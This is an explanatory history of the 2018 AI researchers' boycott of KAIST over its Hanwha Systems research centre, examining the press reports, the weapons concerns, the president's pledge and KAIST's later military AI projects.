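# The 2018 AI Researchers' Boycott of KAIST over Autonomous Weapons

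## The research centre and what was reported about it

In April 2018, more than 50 artificial intelligence and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organised the boycott. KAIST had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February, and the researchers feared the centre would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, pledged that the university would not research autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

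People still cite the boycott in arguments about whether scientists can restrain the military use of their work, because it looks like a quick and complete success. It won a statement from KAIST, but whether it changed any research there or affected the development of autonomous weapons elsewhere is a separate question. The first questions are what the centre was for and whether the boycotting researchers described it correctly.

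### The university, the company and the weapons

KAIST, formerly the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run research university. In the notes to their boycott letter, *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), Walsh, Williams and colleagues counted 60 professors working on AI there. Hanwha Systems is the defence-electronics arm of Hanwha Group, a conglomerate that began in 1952 as Korea Explosives Co. Hanwha Systems' products include military command and communication systems, guided weapons and electronic-warfare equipment.

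An autonomous weapon, also called a "lethal autonomous weapons system" or "killer robot", is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone that flies itself to a waypoint and then waits for an order to strike does not meet this definition. Specialists often classify weapons by the human operator's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for a command before it fires. With a human "on the loop", it can fire by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody supervises it in real time.

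Critics of such weapons want to preserve meaningful human control, a standard that requires a person to have real control over the choice of targets and the use of force. No agreed legal text defines it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote of control over "identifying, selecting, and engaging targets" and over individual attacks. This wording does not specify how much time and information the person needs for the control to count as meaningful.

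Walsh had been working on the issue for some years. In July 2015 he and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of researchers signed it. They argued mainly that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need expensive and scarce materials, so every significant military power could afford to mass-produce them, and they would then reach black markets, terrorists and dictators. In August 2017 more than 100 founders of AI and robotics companies sent the UN a similar appeal.

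The UN forum for discussing autonomous weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states agreed in November 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts, which took place in May 2014. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2016 primer, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that most member states were still trying to understand what "autonomy" meant. Formal talks began only in November 2017. By then 22 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, but the CCW works by consensus and Russia refused to support one. The next session was due in April 2018.

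South Korea chaired a session at these meetings in 2015, and its delegation said it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". A KAIST representative gave a presentation the following year.

### Four tasks

The Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence opened on 20 February 2018. New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons* reproduced KAIST's own description of its four projects: AI systems for command and decision-making, navigation algorithms for "mega-scale unmanned undersea vehicles", smart systems for aircraft training, and technology for tracking and recognising objects. Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part, and Hanwha Systems would send its own people as each subject required. A Hanwha publicity official told the Korea Times that the goal was to complete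 the work by the end of the year. Ten months is very little time to build a weapon and better fits software components or early prototypes, though the official's target is weak evidence about a research plan.

None of the four is a weapon, but the centre was clearly not a civilian laboratory. Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, said at the time that the company would offer customers systems combining AI with existing "weapons systems". Park Jae-hyuk recalled the remark in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* in April, when KAIST was describing its partner to the press as merely an IT firm.

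### The Korea Times article

The boycott letter and the press release that closed the boycott both draw on one newspaper article, Jun's *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, so its wording matters. In the opening sentence, Jun writes that the two partners are developing AI "to be applied to military weapons" and "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". The second phrase is the reporter's framing, and the article quotes nobody from KAIST or Hanwha saying it.

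Three paragraphs later, Jun defines AI arms as weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control". The examples are a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar in flight, unmanned submarines, and armed quadcopters. This passage describes AI arms in general and uses conditional verbs. The Hanwha official's list of the centre's four tasks comes afterwards and does not include the missile or the quadcopters. It does include the submarine, but as a vehicle that needs a navigation algorithm rather than as a weapon. A hurried reader could easily take the whole article for a description of the centre, especially under that headline.

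The source of the clause about global competition is uncertain. In April, Park, also writing for the Korea Times, attributed it to a press release in which the partners supposedly announced that they were joining the competition. If so, the researchers had the partners' own statement to rely on, not just a reporter's wording. But Park paraphrased the release without quoting it, and the phrases that others quoted from KAIST's announcement are much milder. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for example, quoted an aim to "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". KAIST later removed its news item about the opening from its website without giving a reason.

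In their letter, Walsh and colleagues introduced Jun's sentence with the words "It has been reported", which made clear that they were relying on a report. But they presented the sentence, which was a reporter's aside, as a statement of the centre's goals. They left out the passage about killing without human control.

*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the organisers' closing press release, which went much further. In it, the organisers joined the two passages with a few words of their own, stating that KAIST was reportedly joining the competition *by developing weapons* that would search for and eliminate targets without human control. Jun had not reported this. The altered version came after KAIST had given its pledge, so it cannot have helped to secure it, but it now appears at the top of the Future of Life Institute's page on the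 boycott.

News coverage varied in the same way. New Atlas put "to develop autonomous weapons" in its headline, but none of the tasks it listed mentioned them. C4Defence's *Artificial intelligence research centre set up in Korea* kept the tasks and staffing but dropped the material on killer robots, so it read as ordinary defence-industry news. Walsh told Times Higher Education that he had been informed the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. This matches the published list so closely that his informant had probably just relabelled those tasks as weapons, although Walsh may have known something more.

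### How the tasks could feed a weapon

The centre's list of tasks deserved some suspicion even when read correctly. To target an object, a system has to detect it, identify it, track it, rank it against other targets and finally engage it. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey of existing weapons, follows this process through one type after another, and two of KAIST's four tasks are directly part of it.

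Object tracking and recognition covers the first three steps. A machine that can do these needs little more to be able to kill, as the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun from the South Korean company DODAAM, shows. It can reportedly lock on to a human-sized target at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. DODAAM first designed it to carry out the whole sequence by itself, including a spoken warning to the target. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. According to DODAAM, every current user has chosen that mode, but a fully autonomous one remains available. The gun has to find and follow a person in either mode, so KAIST's reported research on object tracking could have been for a surveillance camera, a gun under human command or an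 autonomous weapon.

Command and decision systems affect how forces rank targets and choose a response. The British Rapier air defence system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. At that speed, a person may formally approve each shot and still have almost no chance to judge it. People under pressure can also misjudge a situation when the machine is right. In July 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly showed that an aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew took it for an attacking warplane and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. SIPRI concludes that human supervision does not in itself guarantee reliable use. Command and decision systems were arguably the KAIST task to which a promise about "meaningful" control would be hardest to apply, since they can reduce human judgement without any single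 weapon becoming autonomous.

Undersea navigation is less directly connected to the use of weapons. A late 2019 report on the arms industry by the Dutch peace organisation PAX distinguishes autonomy in navigation and logistics from the more controversial autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. But a very large unmanned submarine can carry weapons, and an operator on shore will often be unable to supervise it because radio hardly penetrates seawater. PAX's *Slippery Slope* raises a similar concern that Boeing's MQ-25, an unmanned refuelling aircraft with origins in a cancelled strike programme, could still evolve into an armed version. Hanwha later moved in this direction. Asia Economy's *Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering and Hanwha Begin Designing Combat Unmanned Underwater Vehicles with Navy* names Hanwha Systems as a partner in a plan for a combat vehicle, and KED Global's *Hanwha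 Systems to develop extra-large UUV platform technology* reports a contract worth 25 billion won for a long-range prototype by August 2027. These projects show where such technology can lead, but they are not evidence that the centre's algorithm went into either vehicle.

The aircraft training system has the weakest connection to autonomous weapons. It would presumably improve pilots' skills, which is a military purpose but has little to do with whether a person or a machine selects the target.

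### Hanwha's record

The campaigners also criticised KAIST over its partner's past. Their first charge concerned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area and are banned by an international convention that South Korea has not signed. Walsh and colleagues wrote that "Hanwha", meaning the group, was involved in producing them and that Norway had excluded the group from its state pension fund. The closing press release incorrectly narrowed this to Hanwha Systems. A Hanwha Systems spokesman told the Korea Times that the producer was Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company.

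The Norwegian records support the spokesman's account. DefenceTalk's *Norway Drops Arms Producers from Pension Fund* (2008) carries the government's statement, which names Hanwha Corporation and adds that the company had confirmed by letter that it made both air- and ground-delivered cluster munitions. PAX's *Worldwide Investments* (2017) still listed Hanwha as a producer ten months before the boycott letter. The charge was therefore true of the group but false of the company that had partnered with KAIST. This difference hardly matters to a researcher who objects to any dealings with the group, but it matters a lot for a claim about what KAIST's partner builds. In any case, cluster munitions have no bearing on autonomy.

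Hanwha Corporation has since left the cluster munitions business. It spun the business off and sold most of its shares in it for 7.8 billion won to a company set up mainly by the departing employees, as Park So-yeon reported in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business*. The fund's Council on Ethics accepted this in its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021). Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, then ended the exclusion, as its *Decisions on exclusion and revoking of exclusion* records.

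The closing press release added a charge that was not in the boycott letter, describing Hanwha Systems as the builder of "a fully autonomous weapon, the SGR-A1 Sentry Robot". The SGR-A1 is a camera-equipped gun turret for guarding the border with North Korea. Samsung Techwin built it, completing development in 2006. That company later became part of Hanwha Group and is now Hanwha Aerospace, a different firm from Hanwha Systems. SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as already retired in November 2017.

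The gun's autonomy is harder to settle. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) collects the conflicting reports. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organisations and a study for the US Office of Naval Research described the gun as able to fire by itself under supervision. The leader of Samsung's own team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green infers from this that the robot could make the decision itself, though the word "should" is weak evidence for that. Samsung Techwin repeatedly denied that the gun had this ability. Velez-Green points out that the company would have had reason to deny it either way, and concludes that outsiders cannot be sure.

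Two years later, SIPRI gave an account closer to the manufacturer's. It said the SGR-A1 could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder through the turret's audio equipment and decided whether to fire. Human Rights Watch (2012), which went on to coordinate the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, had captioned a photograph of the gun as "a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon" that fires if a human grants the command. The dispute matters because a gun that fires unless somebody stops it would count as an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. But the press release stated as fact a claim that specialists doubted and that the campaign's leading member had put more cautiously.

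### What the public record held in March 2018

Most of the information needed to assess the reports about the centre was public before the boycott. Norway had published its reasons ten years earlier, SIPRI's survey was four months old, and anyone could compare the February article with KAIST's list of tasks. A careful reader would have concluded that KAIST was doing weapons-related research with an arms company, that it had announced no autonomous weapon, and that its work on tracking and command systems could be used in one.

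In its announcement, KAIST set no limit on how the work might be used. It did not indicate who would decide whether the tracking software would be attached to a gun, or what the university would do if Hanwha asked for that. On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, with a copy to Shin, to ask for clarification about the "weaponization" of the centre's systems. This was an appropriate request given the evidence available. Walsh and his co-signatories had also sought assurances from KAIST and, by their account, had received none.

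## How the boycott was called, answered and lifted

### A month of private letters

Walsh had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018). Stuart Russell, an AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled in Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president. As far as Russell knew, neither got a reply. By his account, Walsh proposed a boycott after two weeks and asked a number of researchers to sign.

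Russell's account needs one correction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots addressed its letter to the foreign minister and only sent Shin a copy. Much of the letter concerned things a university cannot provide, such as a national law against fully autonomous weapons and an explanation of South Korea's views at the UN meeting in April, so Shin could reasonably have left it to the ministry. His failure to answer Walsh is harder to excuse, though after two weeks it could still have been inattention rather than evasion. Russell also wrote privately to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST. Kang apparently knew nothing about the agreement with Hanwha, which KAIST had made after he left office.

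### Five days in April

The organisers planned to release their open letter on Wednesday 4 April. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST denied intending to work on autonomous weapons after the magazine contacted it. According to Global News' *Scientists threaten to boycott South Korean university over AI weapons*, which carries Reuters' interview with Walsh, the university responded within hours of the announcement. Private letters had not produced such a response in the month before the boycott became public.

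Walsh later said that KAIST gave its assurances the day after the announcement. Both timings can be right, because Times Higher Education was already quoting Shin's statement on 4 April, and KAIST issued it publicly in South Korea on Thursday 5 April, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott over alleged contribution to development*.

Walsh called the quick reply a success but did not lift the boycott at once. He told Reuters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions" by agreeing to refrain from developing autonomous weapons and to ensure meaningful human control, but that he had to speak to everyone who had signed. He told Times Higher Education that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered". Noel Sharkey, a University of Sheffield professor and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, welcomed a letter from Shin. But he told reporters that the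 signatories needed a little time to discuss KAIST's relationship with Hanwha, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. KAIST also emailed the signatories directly and told the press that some had replied to thank it for the clarification.

The boycott ended on Monday 9 April. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* reports that Walsh announced the end that Monday, and Sohn's *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST over alleged development* reports that KAIST announced it the same day. TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018) explicitly gives the date. The alternative date of 6 April probably comes from Crowder's (2018) short commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is dated 6 April and describes the boycott as over. But Crowder places the open letter "last week" and the UN meetings "this week", so he must have written or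 updated the text in the week of 9 April.

The boycott of visits and joint projects lasted five days, including a weekend, so it had hardly any time to take effect. News reports from that week mention no cancelled visit or suspended project. Times Higher Education called it a "threatened boycott" even when reporting its end, which is probably a better description of what KAIST was responding to.

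### Fifty-seven names

The closing press release, which Conn reproduces, gives 56 signatories. The published list has 57 names, including Walsh's, and *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university* (Cuthbertson, 2018) also gives 57. The lower figure is correct if one excludes Walsh as the organiser, but it may be a slip. Whoever compiled the list evidently did so in a hurry, since it misspells several names and the abbreviation of Walsh's university. The figure of 30 countries is correct if one counts Hong Kong and Taiwan separately, as the list does.

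Nobody from South Korea signed. Walsh had named the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries with prototypes of autonomous weapons. Four signatories worked in the United States, four in the United Kingdom, one in mainland China and none in Russia.

A short list of signatories suited the boycott better than the thousands Walsh could have sought, as in 2015. A boycott depends on what each person can withhold more than on the number of names, and most of the thousands who signed in 2015 had presumably never dealt with KAIST. The people who joined Walsh and colleagues included Russell, the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the directors of several research institutes. A university that wants to rank among the world's best has reason to care about their invitations and joint projects. Walsh could also recruit such a group within a few weeks and,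 when KAIST replied, ask it over a weekend whether Shin's statement was good enough, which he could hardly have done with thousands of people.

The short list of signatories also had drawbacks. Walsh presented the boycott as a message from the AI and robotics community, but 57 professors could not show by themselves what the whole field thought, so they had to rely on the 2015 letter for that. A South Korean signatory might also have been able to ask colleagues what the centre was doing before everyone else signed a letter based on one newspaper article.

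### One laboratory or the whole university

The signatories declared that they would boycott collaborations with "any part of KAIST". They would not visit KAIST, host visitors from it or contribute to any research project involving it. KAIST had assigned 25 researchers to the centre, so nearly everyone affected by a long boycott would have had no part in the centre.

Crowder reports that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Matthew Hutson of *Science* that it was "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over research at a single laboratory.

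Crowder wrote that maybe Arkin had a point, but that the UN meetings that week were likely to accomplish little, and perhaps only extreme actions had a chance to slow the development of killer robots. He was defending the boycott as necessary while conceding that it might be unfair to uninvolved people. That defense works only if extreme actions do slow development, and he gave no evidence that they do.

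Russell did not mention Arkin when he spoke to Hsu, but he admitted that he normally had "misgivings" about boycotts. He considered this one appropriate because AI researchers had already broadly and publicly opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He also compared their responsibility to that of doctors, who have a strict policy against taking part in executions. The researchers' broad opposition is a good answer to anyone who thinks a few professors were imposing a private opinion, but it doesn't address Arkin's complaint about how many people the boycott would affect.

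A better reply to Arkin is that only KAIST's president, Shin, could give the assurance on its behalf, and a boycott of the centre alone would have put little pressure on him. Researchers who oppose autonomous weapons were unlikely to be working with a defence laboratory anyway, so they probably had no collaboration with it to withdraw. Shin could also spare his uninvolved colleagues at any time by issuing a statement. But Arkin's objection would have been much stronger after a year of refused visits than it was after five days.

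### An assurance, just before a UN meeting

The researchers wrote in their letter that they would continue the boycott until KAIST's president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. That was their only condition, and they did not ask KAIST to leave Hanwha, although HotHardware's *South Korean University Denies Development Of Killer Robots After Facing Boycott* reported that they had.

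This demand matched what the signatories were known to agree on. The 2015 letter had not opposed all military research, and Walsh repeatedly said AI had good military uses, such as clearing minefields. A demand to cancel the contract would have required the signatories to share a much broader objection to arms companies. It would also have forced Shin to choose between the signatories and a large industrial partner, whereas he could give an assurance quickly.

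But KAIST could easily give the assurance without changing anything, and the researchers asked for no means of checking it. The demand also left out part of Walsh's own complaint, since KAIST could meet it in full and still keep its partner. TechCentral.ie reports that Walsh told the press he and his colleagues could not sit back and watch a top university work with "such a controversial industry partner".

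The announcement was timed to precede the CCW meeting of 123 states, which opened in Geneva the following Monday. Walsh hoped the boycott would add urgency to the talks, and after Shin's statement he hoped KAIST would lobby the South Korean government to call for meaningful human control at the meeting. The timing helped attract reporters. It also made the affair awkward for KAIST, as a state-run university, because South Korean diplomats were about to discuss the same weapons in public.

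The Geneva talks may also have hurried the organisers, who lifted the boycott on the day the meeting opened. A clear promise from a leading university was more useful there than an unresolved quarrel. Nobody involved said the timing influenced them, but the press release ending the boycott came out before Walsh had any public answer to his remaining questions.

### What Shin promised

Shin made one promise alongside his denials. In the best-known denial, he wrote that KAIST "does not have any intention" of developing lethal autonomous weapons systems. This described the university's plans in April 2018 but did not commit it to keeping them. He introduced the sentence with the words "I would like to reaffirm", presenting it as KAIST's existing position rather than a concession. The denial also covered only the development of complete weapons systems, so it did not rule out developing software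 that recognises people in a camera image, even if a company later connected that software to a gun.

Shin's promise was that KAIST would do no research that violated human dignity, and he expressly counted work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" as a violation. The researchers had demanded an assurance about what the centre would develop. Shin's promise went further, covering research as well as development across the whole university.

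The words "lacking meaningful human control" can be read in two ways. They could mean that all autonomous weapons lack this control by definition, in which case Shin ruled out every one of them. They could also leave an exception, allowing KAIST to work on an autonomous weapon that an operator watches and can stop, or one whose targets an officer approves hours in advance, and call the control meaningful. Shin may not have been looking for a loophole, because the researchers had used the same phrase in their letter. But KAIST had promised to respect a standard that governments were still trying to define. New Atlas pointed out that the provisional agenda in Geneva made the meaning of "meaningful human control" a central question.

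Walsh read more into the promise than it contained. In his closing statement he was pleased that KAIST would follow "international norms" by ensuring meaningful human control of any future AI-based weapon, but states had not agreed on such a norm. Shin had promised to refrain from certain research, not to ensure that people control whatever weapons Hanwha might build with the results. Walsh's wording also implies he accepted that AI-based weapons might still be built, so Sohn went too far in reporting an assurance that there would be none.

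Shin also wrote that the centre's research activities "do not target individual attacks". His meaning is unclear, but he may have been echoing the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had asked in its March letter about human control "over individual attacks". If so, he did not answer its question, which was whether a person would control each attack. Research on a command and decision system could easily fit his description, since such a system helps officers to direct a whole operation.

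Shin's account of the centre also differed from the list of four tasks KAIST gave in February. In the statement quoted by Times Higher Education, he described algorithms for efficient logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He listed logistics instead of command systems and left out object tracking, the task closest to targeting. He said KAIST's role was to educate researchers and provide consultation, although the university had announced that its own researchers would take part in the projects. It is unclear whether KAIST had dropped the omitted tasks, because Global News attributed the original four to the university in its report on the same statement.

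Vice's *A South Korean university is building killer robots* was wrong to accuse Shin of contradicting the February announcement, because none of the four tasks was an autonomous weapon. The shortened list was a better reason for suspicion, but the organisers did not mention it when they ended the boycott.

### What the settlement left open

Shin did not offer inspections of the centre, publish the contract with Hanwha or define meaningful human control. He set no end date for the pledge and did not say whether it would bind his successors. He promised nothing on Hanwha's behalf, so the company could have taken tracking software from the centre and built it into an autonomous weapon elsewhere without KAIST breaking the pledge. The researchers had not asked for any of this in their letter, so Shin is less to blame for leaving it out.

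Walsh immediately saw a practical problem, telling Reuters that it remained unclear how anyone could establish meaningful human control of an unmanned submarine that was underwater and unable to communicate. An operator could approve a target before the vessel dives, but the situation may have changed by the time it arrives. The vessel could surface for approval, but it would risk revealing its position, and navies use submarines largely because they are hard to find. The problem does not arise if the vessel carries no weapons. KAIST could have given this answer, since its published task concerned only navigation, but neither Shin's statement nor the closing press release addresses the question.

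On Thursday 5 April, while the signatories were still considering Shin's statement, KAIST said that it would keep cooperating with Hanwha and continue its research on defence technologies. Park, who reported this, added that KAIST had signed a memorandum of understanding with the South Korean army in March to establish "advanced combat development systems". The signatories could therefore have known when they lifted the boycott that the centre would keep working with Hanwha, a relationship Sharkey had wanted to discuss first. In the closing press release, the organisers repeated their complaints about Hanwha's weapons and ended the boycott without reporting any change in KAIST's dealings with the company.

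By then KAIST had also removed its notice of the centre's opening. The Campaign had linked to the notice on 5 March, and Vice called it "now-deleted" in the week of the boycott. The notice was the university's own public list of the centre's tasks, and KAIST removed it just when outsiders needed something to compare the centre's later work with. KAIST may only have wanted to stop reporters from quoting it.

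### Verdicts at the time

Walsh called the boycott "an overnight success" that showed the power of scientists when they speak out, and said he would be happy to work with KAIST in future. He told reporters that Shin's response set "a very clear precedent" and that such small steps would eventually lead to an outright ban. The boycott achieved what the letter demanded, since the researchers had asked for an assurance and received one. The claim in the headline of Hsu's article that the threat had "terminated" a killer robot project was wrong.

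In the same article, Russell said, "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for." Bengio said he was satisfied for the time being and open to more boycotts of this kind. "Even if it does not work all the time, it's worth doing it," he told Hsu, because the most important side effect was to educate people, governments and organisations about the moral aspects of AI.

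Russell cared more about whether KAIST would keep to its president's declaration. He said many of the signatories had suggested keeping an eye on the university's work "to see if the President's declaration has meaning". The closing press release did not assign anyone to do this.

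## What KAIST did after the pledge

### An ethics subcommittee and a forum

Apart from Shin's statement, KAIST's first visible response was to set up an ethics subcommittee on AI, which it had done by June 2018 (Jun, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*). The subcommittee was meant to study the ethical questions that AI raises, including how people can stay in control of intelligent systems. Jun mentioned the boycott as background but did not report that the subcommittee had any power to inspect, approve or stop research projects.

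The subcommittee's place in the university makes such a power unlikely. KAIST put it under the KAIST Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of six institutes in a larger research body. Jun's list of that body's members includes neither the centre that KAIST shared with Hanwha Systems nor the institute that runs much of the university's security research. The subcommittee therefore probably had no authority over the professors whose work had prompted the boycott. Searches in Korean and English found no defence project that it reviewed and no later mention of it. Small university committees seldom make the news, so it may still meet, but there is no evidence that it ever acted as a check on defence research.

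On 21 June, just over ten weeks after Walsh called off the boycott, KAIST hosted a public forum called "Taming Artificial Intelligence" and invited him to speak. His announced subject was the arguments for and against autonomous weapons and the UN talks about banning them. According to UnBias, a research project to which another speaker belonged, the other talks covered the activities of Japanese AI researchers, the ethics work of an international engineers' association, and what ethics to teach future AI. Korean journalists came to follow up on the boycott.

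Nobody from South Korea had signed the boycott letter, so the forum gave Walsh a useful chance to make his case in the country. But the listed topics did not include KAIST's own defence work. The university's interest in ethics also predated the boycott. One of the groups behind the event, which was building software to infer people's emotions, had been studying the ethics of AI since December 2016.

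### The centre disappears from view

A Hanwha official said in February 2018 that the centre aimed to finish its four tasks by the end of that year. Korean-language searches found neither results from those tasks nor an announcement that the centre had closed. It may have finished on time and closed without an announcement, as short industrial projects often do, or its researchers may have continued the work in later programmes. There is no sign that the boycott ended it. KAIST said during the boycott that it would continue working with Hanwha, and by 2020 the two were starting new projects together.

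Some later projects resemble the original tasks. The closest to the undersea navigation task is a swarm of unmanned underwater vehicles for search and rescue, led by Hanwha Systems with KAIST as a partner. The defence news publisher Janes reports a budget of about 25 billion won (22 million dollars) and planned completion in 2025. The sponsor, a state institute for marine technology, wanted the vehicles for accidents at sea. KAIST's *연구센터 현황조사* (2026), a survey form for its research centres, lists a 2020 project with the company Naviworks to put AI agents into online military training. Neither source links the work to the centre. Neither project comes close to breaking the pledge, because rescue vehicles and training software do not attack anyone.

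It is less clear what happened to the object-tracking and command software, which were the parts of the centre's work closest to targeting.

### New projects with Hanwha

KAIST would break the pledge, as Shin worded it, only by researching autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. The signatories had hoped for more, and Conn records that they ended their letter by urging KAIST to "work instead on uses of AI to improve and not harm human lives". Russell would evidently have preferred KAIST to drop the Hanwha contract. But Walsh approved of some military uses of AI, so army funding alone did not put a project in conflict with the signatories' hopes.

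The hardest Hanwha project to judge began in June 2020. Kim (2020), also writing for Janes, describes a 19 billion won programme to operate teams of unmanned boats alongside crewed ships. The state's Agency for Defense Development led it, Hanwha Systems and KAIST took part, and the partners expected it to run through 2024. They planned to use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to approach human performance in areas such as "situational awareness and mission engagement".

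In military usage, "engagement" often means attacking a target, though here it could simply mean carrying out a mission. Kim's description fits both. The research broke the pledge if the software was to decide when a boat opened fire, with nobody approving the shot, but not if it was to steer patrols and report what they found. Either way, the programme is hard to reconcile with the last sentence of the boycott letter.

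Two months later, Hanwha Systems signed a three-year agreement with KAIST's Graduate School of AI. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* reports that the partners would look for research projects together and run joint trials for the company's AI platform, HAiQV. Hanwha Systems would also give the school's students preference for internships and jobs. The agreement named no weapon, so it did not break the pledge. But it conflicted with the hopes of the signatories who objected to Hanwha, because KAIST was now helping the company recruit AI researchers as well as doing research with it.

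KAIST also works with Hanwha Aerospace, the successor to the firm that built the SGR-A1 sentry gun. In July 2023 they opened a research centre on campus, the Autonomy Hub. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* describes the centre's aim as enabling unmanned military vehicles to find their way across rough ground without prior information. This does not break the pledge, because a vehicle can choose its own route without choosing whom to attack. Signatories who disliked Hanwha as a partner would still have had reason to object.

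An electronic warfare centre at a facility inside KAIST comes closer to military decisions. Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* reports that the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries set it up with Hanwha Systems and the AI company Funzin. Funzin's announcement in Venture Square, *펀진, ‘AI-전자기전 특화연구센터’ 개소*, also lists KAIST as a partner. The centre aims to detect, analyse and rank threats in real time, and Funzin wants to use the centre to introduce decision support and develop components for South Korean electronic-warfare weapons.

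Electronic warfare mostly means jamming or deceiving radar and radio, and software that advises a commander leaves the decision with the commander, at least formally. As described, the centre does not break the pledge. But its work is similar to the "command and decision systems" on KAIST's original list, and it raises the same doubt about how much control a hurried commander would have. Work on weapon components also conflicts with what the letter urged.

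In July 2025 Hanwha Systems signed a further agreement with more than ten universities and companies, including KAIST. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development* gives its purpose as "self-reliance in defense AI technology". That purpose is too broad to compare with the pledge, but the agreement shows that KAIST and Hanwha Systems were still partners seven years after the boycott.

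### Drones, missiles and the army on campus

KAIST's defence work extended well beyond Hanwha. In 2019 it won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, intended to secure core technologies and draw talented people into defence research. Two of its professors also obtained a six-year, 3.6 billion won laboratory project on groups of unmanned systems. These stated purposes are too general to show a breach, but KAIST had clearly not moved away from military AI in the year after the pledge.

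In December 2020, at a ceremony in the president's office, KAIST opened the Theatre Defense Research Center to study guidance and control, with support from the Agency for Defense Development and the state's arms procurement agency. *Research Center*, a list kept by KAIST's aerospace department, also describes the centre's work as fundamental research for defence in the upper atmosphere. Guidance software steers something towards a target but need not choose the target, so this work does not break the pledge as described. It was still very different from the civilian work that the signatories had recommended.

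The institute that oversees this centre moved directly under the provost in September 2021, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*. KAIST lists research groups there on autonomous systems, sensors and missile defence. KAIST's *Background and Vision* includes preparing the country for "changes in the nature of warfare" among the institute's purposes.

Some of KAIST's military projects are much easier to reconcile with the pledge. In March 2023 it announced a 12.95 billion won project to develop small drones in cooperation with Chungnam National University and the regional agency Daejeon Technopark. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Begins Development of Military Ultra-Small Nano and Transformable Drones* describes a tiny helicopter that scouts for a squad of soldiers and a quadcopter that can land on rough surfaces such as tree branches. A month earlier, the procurement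 agency had opened a 22.1 billion won centre at KAIST for surveillance from space, Jang reports in *'The Era of Space Security' Begins*. Neither project, as described, breaks the pledge or clearly conflicts with what the signatories wanted. But the drone team also wanted its transformable model to perform "diverse missions", which would be a serious concern if they included attack.

The South Korean army opened a research centre at KAIST in May 2023. Lee (2023), in *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*, reports that the army moved the centre from its headquarters and expanded it from two divisions to five, including one for unmanned and manned systems and one for AI and cyber operations. An army official said it was the first South Korean military organisation inside a civilian educational or research institution.

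The pledge covered only KAIST's own research, so hosting the army's centre does not break it. But signatories who wanted the university to work on other uses of AI are unlikely to have welcomed the move.

### Swarms and missile makers

KAIST's work with LIG Nex1, a South Korean developer of missiles and unmanned systems, is probably the most likely place to find a breach of the pledge. The company takes part in KAIST's Defense Intelligent Swarm Systems Research Center, which a state technology agency supports. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation* lists joint projects that include software to run a swarm, research on combat that combines crewed and unmanned systems, and applications in "surveillance, reconnaissance, and interception". In July 2025 the two agreed to set up another centre, for autonomous defence systems.

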